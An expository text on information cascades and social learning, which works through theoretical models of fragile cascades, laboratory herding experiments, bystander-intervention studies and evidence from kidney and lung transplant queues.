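The cascade in Carol's queue is easy to break, even after a hundred people in a row have acted. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues call a cascade fragile if a new public signal, no more accurate than one person's private signal, would have some chance of breaking it. The cascade breaks when the next person's choice again depends on her own signal.

With signals of accuracy 0.7, the odds on a good project are still 3.05 to 1 after a hundred acts, the same as after Ann's and Bob's. If those hundred acts had been separate decisions, the odds would be more than 10³⁶ to 1.

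The evidence behind a cascade stays weak because the cascade starts as soon as the public evidence outweighs one private signal. The last choice before then can add at most one more signal, so a cascade in this model is never based on more than the equivalent of two signals.

### News after a hundred identical choices

Suppose a public test that is right 70% of the time now gives a bad result for the project. The odds that the project is good fall to 1.31 to 1, so the 101st person follows her own signal. If it is bad, she puts the probability of a good project at 0.36 and declines. If it is good, she puts the probability at 0.75 and acts, and the cascade resumes. If she declines, the next person also follows his own signal, and a second refusal in a row starts a down cascade.

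Across all possible sequences, this one result turns later people against a bad project 62% of the time and against a good one 11% of the time. Later people are right 77% of the time when they respond to the result, compared with 57% if everyone had ignored it and kept acting.

Bikhchandani and colleagues showed in 1992 that a public signal can break a long cascade even if it is less accurate than a private one. Here, any accuracy above about 0.57 is enough, because Carol was only that confident when her own signal was bad. They also calculated that when all signals have accuracy 0.75, the 1,000th person has an 81% chance of being in a correct cascade with no public signals, 86% with an average of one per thousand people, and 98% with ten.

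A better-informed latecomer can also break a cascade. In Carol's queue, anyone whose signal is more than about 75% accurate should follow it, even if a hundred people have chosen the other option. *Informational herding with model misspecification* (Bohren, 2016) describes an experiment by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues in which some participants had better signals than the rest. These experts broke 65% of cascades after two identical choices, but only 15% after five or more. They seem to have treated a longer run as stronger evidence, although in this model the extra choices add no information.

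A cascade's length can be evidence when refusals are hidden. In Guarino and colleagues' line of 19 people, a person with a bad signal who saw that 18 others had acted put the odds that the project was good at 161 to 1. A bad result from a public test would lower those odds only to 69 to 1.

Real reversals are hard to attribute to the fragility of cascades. In one New Mexico village, the share of 84 growers who planted a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949. Bikhchandani and colleagues offer this as a possible case of a wrong cascade that reversed. But the villagers gave up the corn because they disliked its taste, so the reversal may have come from their own experience of eating it.

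### Herds held together by sanctions

People also conform because a choice benefits them more when others make it too, because they like to fit in, or because others punish those who don't conform. These pressures usually grow as more people conform, while the evidence behind a cascade stops growing.

Suppose that, once most people act, anyone who declines loses 0.2 through others' disapproval. Acting is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a good project is above 0.3, instead of 0.5. After the bad test, a person with a bad signal puts that probability at 0.36, so she still acts. If she stood to lose 0.5 through disapproval, only proof that the project was bad would stop her.

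Such a herd can still collapse suddenly. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite Timur Kuran's work on revolutions, in which people become more willing to oppose a government openly once they believe it will fall. They are responding to what they expect others to do, so a small piece of news about the government's merits may make little difference.

### When the right choice may have changed

A cascade can break without any news about the project if people think the right choice may have changed. In the 1992 example, signals are right 90% of the time and a cascade has formed by the 100th person. Before the next person chooses, there is a 10% chance that a new coin toss decides whether the project is good. Half of these tosses leave the project as it was, so the right choice changes 5% of the time.

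At this signal accuracy, a cascade of acting is right 94% of the time. The possible change lowers that to 90%. If the 101st person then gets a bad signal, her estimate that acting is right falls to 48.8%, so she declines. Without the possible change, she would have acted. If the next person also gets a bad signal, the queue switches to declining. The chance of two bad signals in a row is 9.35%. Including slower reversals, the total chance of a switch is about 10.3%.

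People noticing a real change account for 4.2 percentage points of that total, which is less than half. Another 5.1 points come from cases where the original cascade was wrong all along, and the possibility of a change led people to use the signals that could correct it. The remaining 1.0 comes from cases where misleading signals turn people away from the right choice. If everyone could see everyone's signals, behaviour would change only about 5% of the time.

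However, this result depends on the accuracy of the signals and the chance of a change. If signals are 70% accurate, the same possible change still leaves a person with a bad signal believing there is a 53% chance that the cascade's choice is right, so the cascade continues. Breaking it would require a chance of change above about 10.5%.

If the state can change after every choice, the doubts add up. Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith (1998), in *Social learning in a changing world*, prove that every cascade then ends, even if no new evidence arrives. Let ε be the chance of a change after each person. During a cascade nobody reveals anything, so the social belief's distance from one half shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε with each person. Eventually somebody's own signal matters again. For signals of accuracy p, the longest possible cascade is the following number, rounded down:

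log(1 − 2p(1 − p)) / log(1 − 2ε)

| Chance of a change after each person | Longest cascade, p = 0.7 | Longest cascade, p = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 272 people | 99 people |
| 1% | 26 people | 9 people |
| 5% | 5 people | 1 person |
| 10% | 2 people | None |
| 25% | None | None |

A cascade on one option can start only if ε is below p(1 − p), which is never more than one quarter. If ε is above three quarters, the state switches so regularly that people may fall into a cascade of alternating choices.

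An onlooker may not notice when a cascade ends. If the next person's signal agrees with the herd, she makes the same choice as everyone before her and a new cascade begins. With p = 0.7 and a 1% chance of change, the social belief never rises above 0.84, however long the run.

*The Emergence of Fads in a Changing World* (2022) finds that when the state changes slowly, rational people's choices change more often than the state in the long run. This happens even though cascades make people slow to respond to real changes.

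### What a lone refusal shows

Suppose one person declines during a cascade of acting. In the 1992 model, Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that later people ignore her, as if she had made the expected choice. That is reasonable if she declined by mistake, or if she wants the opposite of what everyone else wants and so would have declined with either signal.

If she followed her own signal regardless of what others chose, her refusal counts as one bad signal and breaks the cascade, as the bad test did. If she is an expert whose signal has accuracy 0.9, the odds fall from 3.05 to 0.34. The next person declines even with a good signal, so a single refusal reverses the herd.

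Observers seldom know why someone declined. Suppose a few people are experts of this kind and a few others would decline for reasons unrelated to the project. After one refusal early in the herd, the next person uses her own signal only if those others are less than 2.5 times as common as the experts.

Once people know such experts exist, the absence of refusals is also evidence. If each group makes up 1% of the population, a hundred acts in a row raise the odds from 3.05 to about 6.9, because an expert might well have turned down a bad project by then. One refusal would lower the odds only to about 4, and the herd would continue.

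People who trust themselves too much can help those who decide after them. If Bob slightly overrates his own signal, he follows it when it conflicts with Ann's choice instead of tossing a coin. If the others know this, his choice reveals his signal, which raises the chance of a correct cascade from 75% to 81%.

### When good information comes too early

Public news does no harm once a cascade has started, because people's choices have already stopped revealing anything. Before that, it can make people stop using their own signals too soon. If a public test with accuracy 0.71 comes out before Ann chooses, everyone follows it, including Ann. People far back in the queue are then right 71% of the time instead of 75%, the same harm that a slightly better-informed Ann caused in the earlier example.

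If the test had an accuracy of 0.69, Ann would follow her own signal, and the long-run figure would rise to 80%.

Even a barely informative public announcement can do harm. In another example from the 1992 paper, private signals can be low, middling or high, and the announcement is right only 51% of the time. Without the announcement, the first person declines only if her signal is low. After a bad announcement, she also declines if her signal is middling, so the second person learns less from her refusal. On average, the announcement reduces the second person's expected gain by about a quarter.

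Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore doubt that health authorities should always rush to publish sketchy findings. Early reports that oat bran lowers cholesterol made it popular. A new study then ended the fad, and a later one suggested that oat bran was moderately effective after all.

For the same reason, it can be better to let the least informed people choose first. The ancient Hebrew high court had its junior judges vote first, and so do some modern courts, such as those of the US Navy (an example given by Bikhchandani and colleagues). Suppose a court has two junior judges whose signals are each right 70% of the time and a senior judge whose signal is right 80% of the time. Each judge votes for the verdict she thinks more likely to be right, and follows her own signal if the two verdicts seem equally likely. If the senior judge votes first, the juniors always follow her, and the court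 is right 80% of the time. If the juniors vote first, the senior judge settles their disagreements, and the court is right 83% of the time.

This order doesn't prevent cascades, since two juniors who agree outweigh the senior judge's signal. It is also unlikely to arise by itself, because the best-informed person tends to act first, as in Zhang's model. The 1992 paper suggests applying the idea to medicine by not telling a second doctor what the first concluded.

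### Small errors about other people

These calculations assume that people know how others make their choices. Bohren studies a queue in which some people watch earlier choices and the rest use only their own signals. Nobody can tell who is who. The watchers all have the same estimate of how common watchers are, and they never revise it.

If their estimate is far too low, they count copied choices as new evidence and may become certain of the wrong answer. If it is far too high, they dismiss agreement as imitation and give too much weight to contrary choices, so every herd eventually breaks. Between these extremes, they learn the truth with probability one. For signals of accuracy 0.7, Bohren's conditions give these limits:

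| True share of watchers | Wrong certainty is possible if the estimate is below | Beliefs never settle if the estimate is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 28% | 69% |
| 70% | 56% | 81% |
| 90% | 85% | 94% |
| 99% | 98.5% | 99.4% |

The true share always lies between the two limits, so a small enough error does no lasting harm. But the margin for error shrinks as fewer people rely only on their own signals.

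Bohren's advice on public information depends on which error people make. If they mistake too many copied choices for independent evidence, as parents might when they see others refuse vaccines, authorities should publish accurate information immediately and often, before a false belief becomes entrenched. If people dismiss too many choices as imitation, authorities have to keep publishing, because a herd on the correct choice will break once publication stops.

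In *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020) study a large population trying to learn a state that can take any value in a range, such as a product's quality from 0 to 1. Each person gets one private signal at the start, then repeatedly meets random others and sees their current choices, so nobody relies on private evidence alone for long. Those choices depend on tastes as well as beliefs, and people don't learn from how their own choices turn out.

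If people know how tastes vary in the population, almost everyone learns the truth. But for any possible state, an arbitrarily small error about tastes can eventually make almost everyone certain of that state, whatever the truth is.

Fake product recommendations can have this effect. Suppose 2% of people always recommend a product, but everyone thinks only 1% do. The share of genuine customers who recommend it rises steadily from 20%, if they are sure its quality is 0, to 80%, if they are sure it is 1. The true quality is 0.5, and people have correctly inferred this from early choices. They expect 50.5% of people to recommend the product, but 51% do. They conclude that its quality is about 0.508, so more of them recommend it, and the share of people recommending it is again slightly higher than they expected.

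In the paper's simplified version of the model, everyone sees the whole population's choices each round, and after about 90 rounds they would all be certain that the quality is 1. In each earlier round, a slightly higher quality fully explains what they see, so they have no reason to doubt their estimate of fake recommendations.

The theorem proves this extreme effect only for some small errors. It also concerns the very long run, and a small error may do little damage in the first few rounds. If there are only finitely many possible states, such as good and bad, a small enough error does no harm in this model, because no other state fits the observed choices better than the true one. The more states there are, the smaller the error has to be.

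Frick and colleagues explain that their result differs from Bohren's because some people in Bohren's queue always act on their own evidence alone, so the truth continues to influence what others see. If such people are rare, small errors can again prevent reliable learning. In the last row of the table, where only one person in a hundred ignores the others, misjudging the share of watchers by half a percentage point is enough to do so.

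## Do people in experiments read others' choices and silence correctly?

The damage done by small errors about other people depends on which errors people make, and experimenters have measured these since the 1990s. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) tested a queue like Carol's with the urn game that Baltag and colleagues later analysed. Six people took turns drawing a ball in private and announcing which of two urns they thought it came from. Each ball was a private signal that was right 2/3 of the time, and a correct guess earned money.

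Over 12 sessions, cascades formed in 87 of the 122 rounds in which the draws made one possible, so most people did what the 1992 theory predicts. People whose own ball contradicted a cascade went against the cascade more than a quarter of the time. That would be a mistake if everyone before them had reasoned correctly, but they had some reason to doubt this, because nearly 5% of the people whose ball agreed with the cascade chose the other urn. Anderson and Holt think participants allowed for such errors and so gave their own ball a little more weight. Some participants also just counted signals when Bayes' rule gave a different answer.

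### Cascades that keep breaking

A cascade has little time to break in a queue of only six people. In *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (2007), Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues therefore ran the same task with queues of 20 or 40 people, mostly students at Caltech and UCLA. Signals were correct with probability 5/9 or 6/9. A correct guess paid $1 and a wrong one 10 cents. In theory, each queue should have had one cascade that started within a few choices and lasted to the end.

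| Signal accuracy | People in the queue | Queues | Queues in which the first cascade never broke | Average number of cascades | Average length of a cascade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5/9 | 20 | 116 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.4 choices |
| 5/9 | 40 | 56 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.0 choices |
| 6/9 | 20 | 90 | 12 | 3.0 | 3.3 choices |
| 6/9 | 40 | 60 | 8 | 3.7 | 7.8 choices |

Only 25 of the 322 queues behaved as predicted. More accurate signals made cascades last much longer. In one extra session with a signal accuracy of 3/4, the first cascade survived in 28 of 30 queues.

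The breaks were useful to people later in the queue, because 84% of those who broke a cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted it. After a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right more than 21% of the time, whereas after a right cascade broke, the next one was wrong less than 6% of the time. Cascades late in the queue were therefore right more often than early ones.

If people sometimes break cascades, joining one also reveals some information. Suppose a person goes against a cascade 25% of the time when her ball contradicts it and 5% of the time when it agrees, roughly as in Anderson and Holt's data. Each further decision to join then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.08, so about nine such decisions provide as much evidence as one private signal, whereas in the 1992 model they provide none. Participants who treat a long run as stronger evidence than a short one, as the experts in Bohren's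 example seemed to, are therefore partly right, given how the people before them actually choose.

Goeree and colleagues fitted a model in which people make mistakes more often when mistakes cost them less, and everyone takes this into account. The model fit much better when they also let people overweight their own signals. The best estimate was that participants treated each ball they drew as if it were about two and a half balls.

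An average like this may hide large differences between people. *Behavioral Social Learning* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2009) shows that a mixture of people could produce behaviour closer to the evidence than the 1992 predictions. In its example, half the population weighs evidence correctly, a sixth ignores its own signals, and a third counts its own signals two or three times. The last group would lose money by doing this, but others would learn from its choices.

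### How costly is the bias?

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments of this kind. This gave him enough choices to estimate how often each option was right in a given position, and therefore which choice was best given how others actually behaved. When participants would have earned more on average by following others against their own signal, they usually didn't. The average participant switched only when the odds that their signal was wrong were above 2 to 1, though anything above even odds should have been enough. Weizsäcker calculates that people in these situations earned 53% of what they could have earned, only slightly more than by choosing at random.

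Part of this gap came from the method. Weizsäcker estimated the accuracy of signals from the balls people actually drew, but participants knew only the accuracy the experimenters had announced. If an unlucky run of draws made signals less accurate than announced, the method would count following one's own signal as an error, even though participants could not have known. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, demonstrate the problem with simulated players who hold correct beliefs and occasionally make mistakes. In one simulation, these players made the best choice in 88% of the cases where they should have followed others, but Weizsäcker's method would have put the figure at 61%.

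Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then reanalyzed nearly the same data, 30,683 choices by 2,948 people, using the announced accuracies. Participants followed others in 60% of the cases where they should have, compared with 44% in the original analysis. They followed their own signals in 92% of the cases where that was best. The odds at which people switched fell to about 1.6 to 1. In the cases where they should have followed others, they earned 87% of what they could have. So people do rely too much on their own signals in these games, but the mistake costs them much less than it first appeared.

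Watching others can also help people who already have all the evidence. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups who made repeated choices. One group saw a public set of data, and the other saw the same data and everyone's past choices. Those choices were based on data that everyone had, so they added no evidence and a rational person would have ignored them. Yet the people who saw them chose the best option more often. They probably found the data hard to interpret and learned a sensible reading from others' choices. In cascade models, by contrast, imitation helps because others know something that the imitator doesn't.

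### When nobody seems to have acted

In all these experiments, people see what others chose, including refusals. Cavatorta and colleagues tested what happens when refusals are hidden and people don't know their place in line, the setting in which a down cascade should be impossible. They recruited 195 people, mainly undergraduates at University College London, and put them in groups of 3, 10 or 19. Signals were correct 70% of the time, and good and bad projects were equally likely.

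The researchers asked participants to predict whether a project was good or bad, because "invest" might have sounded like the riskier choice. Predicting "good" was the visible act. To stop participants from guessing their place in line from how long they had waited, the researchers had each one fill in a table before the round began, choosing a prediction for each signal and each possible number of earlier acts. In a group of 19, that meant 38 decisions. The computer then drew the order and the signals and looked up everyone's answers. Groups of 10 and 19 played 15 rounds, and groups of 3 played 30. A correct prediction earned £7 in each of three rounds picked at random for payment.

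Someone with a good signal who sees no one else act should always act. The table shows how often participants did, and how likely the project was to be good in that position. The third column gives this probability if everyone else follows the theory, and the last column gives it based on participants' actual choices.

| Group size | Share who acted on a good signal after seeing no acts | Probability of a good project if others follow the theory | Probability given others' real choices |
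| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 71% | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 46% | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| 19 | 41% | 0.50 | 0.58 |

In the two larger group sizes, most participants declined whether their signal was good or bad when they saw that no one had acted, as people do in a down cascade. The share was 51% in groups of 10 and 54% in groups of 19.

In a group of 19 with £7 at stake, declining would cost a person with a good signal less than half a penny on average if everyone else followed the theory. But people declined so often that silence became weaker evidence. Its likelihood ratio was 0.60 instead of 0.43, because people who saw no acts often came after someone who had drawn a good signal but declined. Given how people actually chose, declining cost about £1.19, because the more people overreact to silence, the less reason each of them has to decline.

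The 41% figure could reflect indifference, since people who thought the choice hardly mattered would split about evenly. The results one or two acts later are harder to explain this way. In groups of 10, when people with a good signal had seen two acts, the project was good 71% of the time, yet 40% of them declined.

Participants also followed the acts they saw less often than they should have. Outweighing a bad signal took 2, 4 or 7 acts, depending on the size of the group. Once they had seen that many, people with a bad signal acted 86%, 66% and 55% of the time, respectively. Even after 18 acts in a group of 19, when the odds that the project was good were about 37 to 1, 17% of people with a bad signal would have declined.

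Together, the two mistakes reversed the main prediction about hidden refusals.

| Group size | Choices to act, predicted | Choices to act, observed | Correct choices, predicted | Correct choices, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 54% | 47% | 72% | 66% |
| 10 | 59% | 40% | 74% | 61% |
| 19 | 59% | 37% | 75% | 63% |

Participants in every group size were right less often, on average, than the 70% they would have achieved by ignoring everyone else and following their own signals. Their main error was failing to act on good projects. In groups of 19, they acted on a good project 49% of the time instead of the predicted 84%, and on a bad one 24% of the time instead of the predicted 34%.

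Cavatorta and colleagues therefore warn against using the theory to decide which numbers a health agency should publish about a new drug. But they didn't run the same task with visible refusals, so the experiment can't show whether also publishing refusals would increase or reduce adoption.

### Why silence counted for so much

Cavatorta and colleagues also estimated how much weight people gave their own signals relative to what they saw of others. In groups of 19, participants counted a good signal as about 0.28 of a signal and a bad one as about 1.9 signals. A good signal should multiply the odds that the project is good by 2.33, but at this weight it multiplies them by only 1.27. That is too little to outweigh even the weaker silence in the experiment, so someone who gives a good signal this weight still thinks the project is probably bad.

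In the earlier experiments, people gave their own signals too much weight. These estimates differ partly because of how those experiments were designed. In the urn game, following others is harmless once one option leads by one choice, and it is right once the lead reaches two. Participants can therefore hardly follow others too much, and any error looks like overconfidence in their own signals. When refusals are hidden, people can follow others too much or too little, and participants made both errors.

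The two errors may also have a common cause. People may compare the number of acts with the size of the group, forgetting that many of the others haven't had their turn. Someone who does this will see no acts as a nearly unanimous rejection and four acts in a group of 10 as lukewarm support, even though four are enough to outweigh a bad signal. This would make her too ready to decline in both cases, and more so as the group grows, which broadly fits the results. If she saw no acts and pictured herself fifth in a line of 10, she would take the silence for four refusals, with a likelihood ratio of 0.03. The correct ratio is 0.44 if others follow the theory, because a person who sees no acts is probably near the front. The experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation against others.

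The table that participants filled in may have made them worse at interpreting silence, because they had to imagine a silent group, along with every other possibility, rather than see one. In Esponda and Vespa's voting experiment, people who drew the right conclusion from behaviour they could see often failed to draw it from behaviour they had to imagine. Someone who sees that nobody has acted might think harder about why. She would also have some idea of how long the others have had to act, which the experimenters deliberately left out of the table.

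### Paying to wait

Participants in these experiments could not choose when to decide. In *The Right Choice at the Right Time*, Sgroi (2003) let participants wait. In the main experiment, 54 people, in groups of nine, each played four games with the two urns. Everyone drew two balls, which gave either a strong signal (two of the same colour, 80% accurate) or no information (one of each). They then had up to 15 one-minute periods to choose an urn. A correct answer in the first minute paid £3.50, and the prize fell by 25p with each minute of delay. After each minute, the experimenter wrote the new choices on a board.

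The best plan for people with a strong signal was to choose at once, because waiting would cost them 20p on average and bring them information worth 0.5p. People with mixed balls should wait one minute, at a cost of 12.5p, to gain information worth 38.5p, and then join the majority. Participants chose at the predicted time in 90% of cases and were at most one minute late in 99%. Given what the others had done, 98% of their colour choices were right.

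Some groups still herded on the wrong urn after misleading early draws. In two further sessions, Sgroi told people the correct answer after each game. In the game after a wrong herd, their average delay beyond the best time rose from 0.06 periods to about 0.4. It didn't rise in the two sessions where people formed a wrong herd but weren't told. Sgroi suggests that a vivid recent failure made such failures seem more likely than they were, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two groups of nine.

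The costs and benefits of waiting differed so much that people could get the timing right with a rough rule of thumb. Silence was also easy to interpret, since a person who waited probably had one ball of each colour, which favours neither urn. The game therefore shows that people understand the value of waiting, but it doesn't test whether they can tell when others' waiting is bad news.

Ivanov, Levin and Peck (2009), in *Hindsight, Foresight, and Insight*, set a harder task that is closer to Dana and Eric's problem. Each participant knew her own cost of investing and had a private signal about the return, which was the same for everyone. She could invest at once or wait and see what happened in the market. The researchers distinguish hindsight, which is drawing the right conclusion from what others have done, from foresight, which is holding off on a profitable investment because the next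 period will bring information.

Participants invested more than the equilibrium predicts. Their behaviour also hardly changed between versions of the game for which several theories, including some that allow for naive reasoning, predicted clear differences. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that simple rules of thumb explain the choices better than any theory based on what people believe about one another. If so, people who wait in such a game may not be drawing inferences from others' silence as the models assume.

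### The smoke-filled room

The best-known experiment on others' inaction comes from social psychology. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Bibb Latané and John Darley (1968) asked male students at Columbia University to fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room, then let smoke in through a small vent in the wall. Of the 24 students who were alone, 75% reported it. Another ten each sat with two of the researchers' assistants, who noticed the smoke, shrugged and went on writing, and only one of these ten students reported it.

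In a third version, three real participants sat together. Someone reported the smoke in three of the eight groups. If each participant had been as likely to report it as a student on his own, someone would have done so in 98% of groups. Afterwards, students who hadn't reported the smoke said they had taken it for something harmless, such as steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Nearly all denied that the others had affected them.

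Latané and Darley's explanation is now usually called pluralistic ignorance. Each person is unsure whether there is a danger, so they keep calm and look at the others. Because everyone does this, each person takes the others' calm as a sign that they have seen nothing to worry about. Inaction is evidence of safety here because acting means raising the alarm, whereas in the house buyer's case it was evidence of a hidden fault.

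The student could reasonably infer from the others' inaction that the smoke was harmless if each of them had decided separately. Suppose a person alone would report dangerous smoke 75% of the time and harmless vapour 20% of the time. Two people independently deciding to do nothing would then be about ten times as likely if the vapour were harmless, since (0.8/0.25)² ≈ 10. But if they are silent only because they are still watching the student and each other, their silence is about equally likely whether or not there is danger. On this account, the student mistakes their waiting for a decision to do nothing.

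In *Pluralistic Ignorance in the Bystander Effect*, Rasmus Rendsvig (2014) models this process in a formal logic of belief and action, comparing three kinds of people. First Responders intervene whenever they believe there has been an accident. City Dwellers represent the apathetic urban residents of popular accounts. Hesitators, when in doubt, look at others and decide based on what they see. In a group of Hesitators, everyone first stops to look, sees that the others aren't intervening, and concludes that no help is needed. Rendsvig finds that only the Hesitators reasonably match the experimental results. The model shows that the explanation is consistent, but people may also stay still for reasons unrelated to inference.

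One such reason is diffused responsibility, where a person believes there is an emergency but expects someone else to deal with it. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, studied it by having students talk over an intercom from separate rooms. One speaker, actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Among students who thought only they could hear him, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. The students couldn't see or hear whether others were reacting, so others' calm can't explain the difference. In the smoke-filled room, by contrast, each student was breathing the smoke himself and had less reason to leave the matter to someone else.

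Embarrassment is harder to rule out, because a student who raises a false alarm in front of two calm strangers may look foolish. *Do Groups Always Inhibit Individuals' Responses to Potential Emergencies?* (Darley, Teger and Lewis, 1973) helps to separate embarrassment from inference. Participants heard a crash from the next room, where a workman seemed to have hurt himself. About 90% of those working alone responded, compared with about 80% of pairs who sat facing each other and about 20% of pairs who couldn't see each other's faces. Both kinds of pair shared the responsibility, and embarrassment should be at least as strong face to face. The likeliest explanation is that people who faced each other saw the other person look startled and knew he was alarmed too.

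Cavatorta and colleagues' participants filled in their tables privately and were paid only for their own accuracy, so nobody could look foolish or leave the task to someone else. They were still reluctant to act, which shows that others' inaction can deter people without either pressure. It doesn't show how much of the effect in the smoke-filled room came from inference.

Later research has weakened the popular picture of passive crowds. Interest in the subject began with the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, which 38 neighbours were said to have watched without helping. *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* (Manning, Levine and Collins, 2007) found no evidence for that story. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer and colleagues, 2011), a meta-analysis covering more than 7,700 participants, confirmed that people are less likely to help when others are present.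 But the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, which people recognise more easily. Pluralistic ignorance would predict this, since people who can see the danger for themselves have less need to judge it from others' reactions.

*Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot et al., 2020) examined security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine conflicts out of ten, and someone was more likely to intervene when more people were present. This is consistent with the finding that each person is less likely to help in a crowd. If ten people each had an independent 21% chance of stepping in, at least one would do so about nine times out of ten.

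## Does silence change real decisions about kidneys, jobs and houses?

An experimenter knows what evidence each participant has, but a researcher studying real choices usually doesn't. Suppose twenty patients refuse a donor kidney and the next one refuses it too. She may have taken the earlier refusals as a bad sign. Or her doctor may have noticed the same flaw as the earlier doctors, and the flaw isn't recorded in the researcher's data. The same problem arises with a worker who has been unemployed for a year or a house that hasn't sold. Flawed houses take longer to sell, so a house that had been on the market for a long time would be less likely to sell even if buyers ignored how long it had been there.

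### A queue in which every offer reveals refusals

When a deceased donor's kidney becomes available in the United States, a regional organisation ranks the compatible patients, largely by waiting time, and offers the kidney to each in turn. A patient who receives an offer knows that everyone ahead of her refused, whereas the house buyer could only guess how many people had the chance to buy. Each patient also has a private signal, her doctor's opinion, and privacy rules and short deadlines make it hard for patients to ask one another why they refused.

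In *The Sound of Silence*, Juanjuan Zhang (2009) studied 9,384 decisions by 338 patients in Texas about 275 kidneys. Patients accepted 2.9% of offers, and the average kidney went to the 34th person in line. After controlling for recorded characteristics of the patient, donor and tissue match, she found that each earlier refusal slightly lowered the odds of acceptance. She estimated that 30 refusals cut the odds by about a third. Flaws missing from the records could also produce this pattern, because flawed kidneys travel further down the queue.

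Zhang therefore looked at 58 pairs of kidneys, each pair from a single donor. The two kidneys in a pair have the same recorded qualities and are offered to almost the same list of patients, yet on average one went to the 30th patient and the other to the 45th. Zhang sees this gap as early evidence that refusals lead to more refusals. But she sorted each pair by which kidney was accepted earlier in the queue, so some gap was inevitable. If every patient had a 2.9% chance of accepting, regardless of what others had done, one kidney in each pair would go to about the 17th patient on average and the other to about the 51st. Real queues are too short for a gap that wide, but positions in the full sample vary so much that two unrelated kidneys, sorted the same way, would be roughly 20 places apart, which is more than the actual gap of 15.

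The pairs also can't show what happens when identical kidneys have different histories. The queue for a kidney ends when someone accepts it, so a patient who is 20th in line for either kidney always follows 19 refusals. The gap shows that luck affects which patient accepts, but little about whether patients learn from refusals.

Zhang's main evidence comes from a statistical model of how patients decide. In the model, each patient weighs the kidney on offer against the chance of a better one later. The offered kidney's value to her depends on recorded facts and on a hidden quality, about which she has a private signal. She also uses Bayes' rule to infer that quality from the earlier refusals, allowing for how choosy the people ahead of her are likely to be.

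In this model, some refusals are much stronger evidence of a poor kidney than others. About 11% of patients who are first in line are there because their tissue matches the donor's perfectly, so a refusal from the first patient is very strong evidence. The next dozen almost always refuse, but their refusals are weak evidence because they can wait for the next kidney, when they will probably be near the front again. Patients further back have lower standards, so their refusals are stronger evidence, until so many people are following earlier refusals that each new one adds little.

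This model fitted the data better than four alternatives. In one alternative, every doctor can see the flaw that the data don't record, so patients have nothing to learn from one another. Zhang's test rejects that alternative, but the result depends on her assumptions about how hidden quality and private signals are distributed. Her sample also leaves out kidneys that everyone refused, which made up more than one in ten kidneys nationally.

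### Sharing the reasons for refusal

Zhang used the estimated model to simulate 10,000 kidneys and compared patients' choices with what they would have chosen if they had known each kidney's true quality.

| What each patient knows | Choices that match full knowledge | Mistaken refusals | Mistaken acceptances | Total expected benefit to patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her own signal | 88.2% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 64.9 |
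| Her own signal and the earlier refusals | 89.1% | 10.1% | 0.8% | 88.6 |
| Her own signal and those of everyone ahead of her | 97.3% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 102.2 |

With full knowledge, the total benefit would be 102.6. Seeing refusals makes patients turn down too many good kidneys, but ignoring those refusals would be worse because patients would accept too many bad ones. Sharing signals removes most of both kinds of mistake. For example, if a patient refused a kidney because of a poor tissue match even though her doctor liked it, the next patient could treat the refusal as good news instead of bad.

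The simulation assumes that doctors report honestly and that their errors are independent. If they all relied on the same misleading test, pooling thirty opinions would help much less. Patients in the simulation also learn the full strength of each signal, which a brief reason for refusal might not convey. American lung patients already learn the reasons for earlier refusals, but lungs still often go unused.

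### Hiding the queue

In *Social Learning in Lung Transplant Decision*, Doval, Echenique and colleagues (2024) studied offers of lungs from 548 donors in 2019 and 2020. In 47% of cases, every patient refused. Patients first had an hour to say whether they were interested, and they said yes more than 95% of the time. Interested patients then made a final decision in order of priority, knowing their place in the queue. A patient's place had no detectable effect on her first answer, but being ten places further back lowered her odds of finally accepting by about 42%.

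This difference might mean that patients learn from refusals, since nobody ahead of them has made a final decision when they give their first answer. Flaws in the lungs that all the doctors can see but the researchers can't would also produce it. Everyone on the list gives a first answer, whatever the quality of the lungs, but the tenth person makes a final decision only about lungs that nine others have turned down. Doval and colleagues also estimate a model of patients' choices, but it doesn't include such flaws.

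Some people have proposed hiding patients' places in the queue so that they judge each organ for themselves. Doval and colleagues simulated this policy and compared it with sharing everyone's private signals. In their model, each lung's hidden quality is either high or low, but even low-quality lungs are medically usable.

| Outcome | Patients know their place | Place hidden | Signals shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
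| Donors whose lungs someone accepts | 47.2% | 83.7% | 48.9% |
| Of these, high hidden quality (share of all donors) | 32.6% | 39.9% | 40.3% |
| Of these, low hidden quality (share of all donors) | 14.6% | 43.8% | 8.6% |
| Average benefit per transplant | 2.52 | 1.83 | 2.71 |
| Total benefit | 620 | 799 | 692 |

Hiding the queue nearly doubles the number of lungs used, but about 80% of the additional lungs are low quality, and the average benefit per transplant falls by more than a quarter. Sharing signals results in only slightly more lungs being used than under the current system, but they are much better chosen.

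The higher total benefit from hiding the queue is weak evidence for hiding it. The measure gives every transplant a value of at least 0.58, however poor the lung, so the total tends to rise whenever patients accept more lungs. The model also leaves out the chance that a patient who refuses will get a better offer later. The patients in Zhang's study consider later offers, and their total benefit falls when they ignore refusals.

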